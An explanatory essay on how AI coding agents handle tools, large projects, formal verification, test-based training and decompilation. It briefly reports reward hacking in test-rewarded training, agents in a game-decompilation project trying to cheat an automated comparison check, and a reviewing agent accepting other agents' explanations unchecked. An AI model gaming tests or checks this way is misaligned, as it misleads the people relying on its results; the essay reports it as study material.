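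Test-time training and prompt tuning both require access to the model's internals. With a closed model offered through an API, a company can use these methods only if the provider allows it, but it can always give the model relevant documentation to read.

Gu and colleagues' own examples suggested that stronger general models might make some of this adaptation unnecessary. Google's Gemma 3 27B used invalid indexing when they asked it for code in Triton, a rare language for programming graphics chips. OpenAI's o1 and o3 didn't make that mistake.

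### Using tools

Gu and colleagues wrote that "most of today's AI coding systems do not invoke tools", though they also listed agents that already used search commands, editors and terminals. They divided skilled tool use into four steps, which are easiest to see in debugging:

1. **Choose the tool.** Comparing inputs and outputs may be enough for a simple bug. A complicated one may need a debugger, which pauses a program so that the programmer can inspect its variables.
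2. **Decide when to use it.** A debugger helps most once there is a suspicion to test.
3. **Invoke it properly.** If the fault is probably in one function, the agent should step through that function and not the whole program.
4. **Interpret the result.** The agent has to decide whether the output reveals the bug or calls for another run.

Gu and colleagues thought agents could learn these steps through repeated practice with real tools, much as models learn to play games. They also wanted tools and models to divide the work. For example, a model could pick out a few suspicious parts of a large codebase for an analysis program that would be too slow to run on all of it.

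By 2026 agents regularly used tools. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude examined the running jobs, tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

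The company chose this example itself, but it also reports results from a test it repeats with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code faster by rewriting, running and timing it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The code is small and the goal is a single number, so the test shows much more about how well a model works with feedback from tools than about how well it handles a large codebase.

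### Thirteen million lines of Lean

A project in Lean, the language that o3-mini had got wrong, gives better evidence about scale. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* puts the total at 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

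According to Anthropic, the first attempts failed because the agents, after some early progress, lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively, a problem Gu and colleagues would have recognised. The team succeeded after it moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that two members of Columbia University's DAPLab built with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha (DAPLab, 2026).

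Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements that shows which theorems depend on which. An agent could use the graph to choose its next task without remembering the whole project. The platform also stores statements separately from proofs, so an agent can use a theorem without reading another agent's proof of it. Every statement has a description in ordinary language, which agents could search to find results to reuse.

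The project used two of the paper's remedies in a different form. The descriptions let agents search for theorems by meaning, which is what Gu and colleagues wanted from better embeddings. The graph gave agents the overview of the project that Gu and colleagues had hoped to train into the model. Anthropic used a general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and mentions no special training on this codebase. At least in this project, a strong general model with good shared records managed without the test-time training or prompt tuning that the paper had recommended for such cases.

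Lean also gives unusually good feedback. If an agent writes Lean 3 syntax or invents a theorem's name, Lean 4 rejects it at once and the agent can try again. An agent writing in D can use a compiler the same way, but compilers won't flag the insecure random numbers in the Java example.

Two other features made the project easier than most software of that size. An agent needs to know only a theorem's statement to use it, whereas an ordinary function may also change data elsewhere or depend on settings that aren't apparent from its name. The agents were also following a published human proof. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, told The Next Web in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

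The agents had to plan within that outline, and they were poor at estimating how long things would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of Mazur's theorem, a major component, but they finished it that evening.

The project is weak evidence about long-lasting design because the goal never changed and no user came back with a new request. Buzzard told Anthropic that such proofs are now robust enough for others to build on, but Anthropic says the code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". Even after Lean confirms that a proof is correct, people still have to judge whether they want to maintain it.

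### Design errors that appear a year later

AI now writes most of the new code at some large companies. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. At Google, the share rose from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

These shares are a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert one into the other, and that the share depends on what a company counts, such as whether it includes scripts that someone runs once and discards. Anthropic found that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

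There is less evidence on whether the code is easy to maintain. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026, though not all agreed. They were judging their employer's product, and nobody had maintained the newer code for long.

An outside study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), is less encouraging. It used records of 300 million work events from 718 companies and relied on differences in when the companies adopted AI tools. It found that coding agents raised programmers' productivity, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. But reviewers may have been more suspicious of AI's work or had larger changes to read, and a review on the day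 of a change can't show how well the code will hold up later.

Solar-Lezama's examples of what AI can't do have changed since 2024, when he told the New York Times that models didn't know "how to track down a bug across a large system" (quoted by MIT News). Claude's work on the crashing training jobs is a direct counterexample, at least for a fault in a system's settings. In May 2026, his example was design. Woods (2026) reports in *Why You Can’t Just Swap Humans for AI* that he said a team may not discover that its software has the wrong design until a year later, when a new feature forces a complete rewrite. With the right design, the same feature would have been simple to add. He said design skills are "hard to train into the models", and that AI will automate tasks whose output people can easily check.

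This argument is stronger than the one from 2024 because it explains why progress on bugs might not carry over to design. An agent can change a program, rerun it seconds later and see whether it still crashes. The restaurant's designer gets no such feedback until the owner asks for a second review.

Researchers could shorten the wait by giving a model an early version of a real project, asking it to add the features that users later requested, one at a time, and measuring how much code it had to rewrite for each. The projects would have to be absent from the model's training data.

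## Saying what code should do and checking that it does

Most requests for software leave out something the programmer needs to know. Gu and colleagues give an example from xarray, a Python library for scientific data. A user wanted it to show fewer rows when it prints a large dataset, and suggested a maximum of 25. The requirement that people be able to change that number came up only in the discussion below the request. SWE-Agent, a coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, was first given only the description, and it failed the hidden test because it wrote 25 into the code as a fixed limit. When it was given the discussion as well, it took the limit from xarray's settings and passed.

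SWE-Agent didn't ask any questions in either run, because the researchers gave it the answer. The example shows how much asking a question could help, but not whether a model would think to ask.

English is less detailed than code, so someone has to fill the gaps, and longer programs have more of them. Some can be filled by convention, since an academic's website should obviously list publications, but the owner has to decide whether it should also show their grades. Gu and colleagues wanted developers to train models to tell these cases apart, estimate their own uncertainty and ask when it matters. Gu told MIT that a model should also mark the parts of its code that a programmer should double-check.

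It is hard to reward a model for asking questions, because the benefit may appear fifty steps later, when the finished patch passes a test it would otherwise have failed. The training method then has to credit the question and not the edits that came after it. Tests also don't measure the time users spend answering. If there is no penalty for questions, the model can learn to ask about everything, and if the penalty is too high, it will go back to guessing. A person or another model also has to answer the questions during training.

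### Specifications that a computer can check

A formal specification removes the ambiguity of English, but someone still has to decide what the program should do. Full functional verification checks a program against a specification of all its intended behaviour, while property verification checks only a few important properties, such as whether the program always finishes. The analysis tool Astrée verified that the 132,000 lines of the Airbus A340's main flight-control software had no run-time errors. This is valuable, but it doesn't prove that the software steers the plane correctly.

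Property verification often rejects correct code. A tool that has to rule out an error for every possible input must reject any code it can't prove free of that error, even if the code is correct. The type checker of the programming language Rust, which enforces memory safety, rejects some correct programs for this reason. False alarms also make users trust a tool less. The makers of Coverity, a commercial bug finder, reported that once more than 30% of its warnings were false, users ignored the tool and missed real bugs.

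The main difficulty in full functional verification is writing a complete specification. Gu and colleagues describe a model that had to write a postcondition, a condition that must hold when a function finishes, in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The function adds an item to a ring buffer, which is a queue of fixed size. The model's postcondition did not require the items already in the queue to stay there.

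To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the queue holds [3, 5] and the program adds 7. The result should be [3, 5, 7]. A postcondition about the new item alone might look like this:

```
after[last] == new_item
```

A function that produces [0, 0, 7] satisfies it, and the verifier would accept the function. The missing condition is that every old item keeps its value and its place:

```
for every position i in before:
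    after[i] == before[i]
```

Even this leaves open what should happen when the queue is full. The function could refuse the new item or overwrite the oldest one, depending on what the queue is for. No verifier can fill this gap, which is the same sort as xarray's 25 rows.

Gu and colleagues hoped that future systems would translate a request into a formal specification, show it to the user in accessible notation and revise it before writing any code. This should help users catch wrong conditions, though missing ones are harder to notice because they don't appear on the screen.

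### Better proofs of given specifications

Models have become much better at writing proofs. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which does much of the proving itself but often needs hints, such as loop invariants. In the DafnyBench benchmark, a model must restore enough missing hints for the verifier to accept a program. The best success rate in the original 2024 study was about 68%.

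A year later, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reported a score of 89.2% for the best model. It also covers vericoding, in which a model receives a formal specification and must write both the program and the proof. The last column counts a task as solved if any model solved it.

| Task | Best single model | All models together |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench: restore hints in 782 programs | 89.2% | 96.8% |
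| Vericoding in Dafny, on the Verina problems | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Vericoding in Verus, on the Verina problems | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| FVAPPS: 4,006 tasks in Lean | 38.0% | 41.8% |

The Dafny and Verus rows for Verina use essentially the same 157 problems, so most of that gap must come from the languages and their tools. The Lean figure is out of date, since Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean eleven months later.

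None of this measures whether a model can write the right specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, notes that DafnyBench requires the model to preserve the intended specification and doesn't fully test whether it could repair a bad one. A model could get full marks for verifying the ring buffer against its faulty postcondition.

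Adding an English description to the formal specification had no clear benefit. On the Verina problems in Dafny, GPT-5 dropped from 76.4% to 68.8% with the description, a loss of about 12 problems, while Gemini Pro gained about three.

### Rewarding code that passes

For most software nobody writes a formal specification, and tests have to do instead. They also drive the training method that Gu and colleagues recommend most, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. It works like this:

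1. **Executable project.** Developers prepare a copy of a codebase with everything it needs to run.
2. **Task.** They take a problem from the project's history or generate a new one.
3. **Attempt.** The model reads, edits and runs the code, usually making many separate attempts at the same task.
4. **Tests.** A program runs the test suite on each result.
5. **Reward.** Attempts that pass earn a reward, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in those attempts.

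In early 2025, the collections of such projects that Gu and colleagues knew of offered a few thousand tasks from at most a thousand repositories, all in Python. The researchers wanted far more, in other languages and for other kinds of work, such as making programs faster. Much of the difficulty is engineering. Every project needs particular versions of other software, and getting an arbitrary project to run is hard enough that they suggest giving the job to agents. The stored copies of a few hundred projects can take hundreds of gigabytes.

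Some rewards take less compute because they don't require running the code. A program can measure how closely the model's patch resembles the human one, or another model can judge the patch. But two correct patches may look nothing alike, so a good solution can get a low resemblance score.

Rewarding a model for passing tests works poorly on very hard problems, even when the tests are perfect. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average and gets 64 tries. The chance of at least one success is about 0.6%. If every attempt fails, they all earn zero, so training can't favor one over another. Partial credit would help, but a half-finished algorithm often doesn't show whether the approach will work, and a flaw in multithreaded code may not appear until all the parts are in place.

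Some hard problems also need new theory. To build FSCQ, a file system with a proof that it recovers from any sequence of crashes, researchers first had to develop a new logic for describing crashes. It's hard to think of a test that could have rewarded partial progress toward that logic.

Incomplete tests cause the opposite problem, because wrong code can pass and earn the full reward. Clumsy code can too, and correct code sometimes earns nothing because the tests are flawed, as some are in SWE-bench. A model may also learn to get a passing result without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Gu and colleagues cite two studies that found this in models trained with reinforcement learning, and they expect it to remain a problem as developers move to more realistic tasks.

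### Rules that models can't break

Programming-language researchers have spent decades developing checks that don't depend on tests, and Gu and colleagues complain that most work on AI for code ignores them. A type checker can reject a program that multiplies a name by a date before anyone runs it. Abstract interpretation computes a safe estimate of the values a variable can take. If `x` is between 1 and 10 and the next line sets `y` to twice `x`, then `y` is between 2 and 20, and looking up item `y` in a list of 30 can't fail.

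These tools tend to need precise specifications, run slowly on large programs and raise false alarms. The authors thought that models could make up for some of these weaknesses, and that the tools could catch some of the models' mistakes. An analyser could check short pieces of generated code for bugs. In a small specialised language, the grammar could restrict what the model writes next, so that it never produces a malformed program. During a refactoring, analysis could show early that a change had introduced an error, so that the model could drop that approach.

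They also suggest an older technique, deductive synthesis. It starts with a simple program that is slow but easy to get right, and applies rewrite rules that make it faster without changing its results. One rule replaces `5*a + 5*b` with `5*(a + b)`, which saves a multiplication. If a model only chooses which rules to apply, a bad choice can leave the program slow but can't make it wrong. This guarantee holds only if each rule preserves the program's results. The example rule does so for whole numbers, but it can change the last digit when applied to the rounded fractions that computers normally use.

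### Helping people review the code

A person usually still decides whether to accept the code, often without reading it closely. Gu and colleagues cite a study of GitHub Copilot in which programmers gave less visual attention to code that the AI had written. In early 2025, the interfaces of agents such as Devin also showed a stream of raw actions too fast, and with too little explanation, for a user to step in at the right moment.

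The authors want tools that make code easier to review. Summaries could explain what the code does. A live display could show the values of variables as the program runs, so that a reviewer of the faulty ring buffer would see [3, 5] turn into [0, 0, 7]. Developers could also train models to write code that is easier for people to follow. The authors concede that the studies behind these ideas mostly covered small codebases and particular languages.

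Solar-Lezama still considered human judgement essential in May 2026. He expects AI to automate easily checked work within a few years, but he told Woods that most tasks are not easy to check and that very few professions consist mainly of tasks that are, so someone has to be able to judge the rest. He compares using AI without that ability to asking for a memo in English when you can't proofread English. According to the summary of his April podcast, MIT CSAIL Alliances' *How Enterprises are Getting AI Wrong with MIT CSAIL Armando Solar-Lezama* (2026), the developers with the strongest foundations benefit most from AI tools.

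He gives no figures for how much work is easy to check, so "most" is his own estimate. His prediction about the checkable part is easier to test.

### Rebuilding games from the finished program

A compiler turns source code into machine code and normally discards the programmer's comments and many of the names. Decompilation tries to recover source code from the machine code. In matching decompilation, hobbyists write code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the published game. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, an agent can work unattended for hours because each attempt either matches or doesn't. According to the same article, volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games in the news in October 2026.

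Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes a project that began without such a check. For a month, three agents rebuilt a first-person shooter while a fourth reviewed their work. They got through about 80% of the game, and it started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable but wrong. The agents had invented some logic, omitted some of the original, and replaced simple memory reads with much slower lookups.

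Heumann blames the lack of a definition of "correct". The team wanted the copy to be both faithful and modernised, so the reviewing agent could not tell an error from an improvement. It also accepted the explanations in the other agents' comments instead of comparing the code with the original.

The team then began automatically comparing its code with the original game, which the Tom's Hardware article *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009. At first, the agents tried to cheat the check. By October, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched byte for byte. Part of the improvement must have come from two more months of work, but without the check the team might have kept believing that the code was good.

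An exact check didn't guarantee success. Lewis (2026), in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, reported in February that work on the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2* had stalled at about 75%, "perhaps for good". Six months later both that game and its predecessor were complete. Lewis (2026), in *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days*, reports that the sequel took 596 days and the original took 84, and attributes the difference only partly to AI. Lewis had nearly two years of practice by then. Experts stepped in on only about 4.8% of the commits (saved changes) that produced a match, but Lewis says the project would have been impossible without them.

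So the checkable part of this work quickly became mostly automatic. But a byte-for-byte check also rejects any improvement that changes the bytes. Heumann's team had wanted to fix bugs and security holes and to run the game on other systems, but it put modernisation and portability aside to concentrate on the original behaviour. A byte match also doesn't show whether the code is readable or legal to publish. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* leaves style, legality and review to human maintainers.

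People can also start treating the check as the goal. On October 15 the hobbyist site decomp.dev, which tracked how much of each game people had matched, announced that it was closing. Its administrator, quoted in Koebler (2026), *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, agreed that AI speeds up the work considerably with guidance, human input and code review. But the administrator complained that people were now spending AI credits just to raise the percentage, and that others were rushing out barely working versions of games that volunteers were still decompiling.

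### Whether AI can do the checking too

Solar-Lezama's conclusion would be much weaker if AI could write the checks and review the results itself, and some evidence suggests it can. Gu and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 learned to write a slow, simple solution to a programming problem and use it to check a faster, more complicated one. AI agents also helped OpenAI find the broken tests in SWE-bench Pro, and Anthropic's retrospective analysis of its automated reviewer was encouraging.

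Agents can also write whole test suites. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, a model has to rebuild a program that it can run but not read. Another agent wrote the tests for all 200 tasks, and Meta kept only tests that the original program passed and a dummy program failed. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a rival set of 50 tasks, adds controls against duplicate tests and cheating. Vetto has its own product to promote, but these precautions are sensible if the tests are used as rewards.

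Some companies have stopped reading the code. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, reports that StrongDM made this a rule in 2025. Willison, a programmer with 25 years of experience, finds that recent models almost always do what he asks, but he doesn't trust the projects he has built quickly. Good documentation and thorough tests used to mean that somebody had spent weeks on a piece of software, and now he can produce both in an hour. He judges other people's software by whether they have used it for months.

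In the successful cases, the work was usually checked against something more reliable than the agent's own reading of a request. ProgramBench uses the original program, and o3 had a precisely stated problem. Heumann's reviewing agent could consult the original game but relied on the other agents' comments.

Without such a reference, the code and its tests can contain the same mistake. An agent that assumes xarray's 25-row limit is fixed can write a test that loads 30 rows and checks that no more than 25 are shown. The test will pass, and a reviewing agent that has read only the same description has little reason to object. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would need to see the discussion or ask the user.
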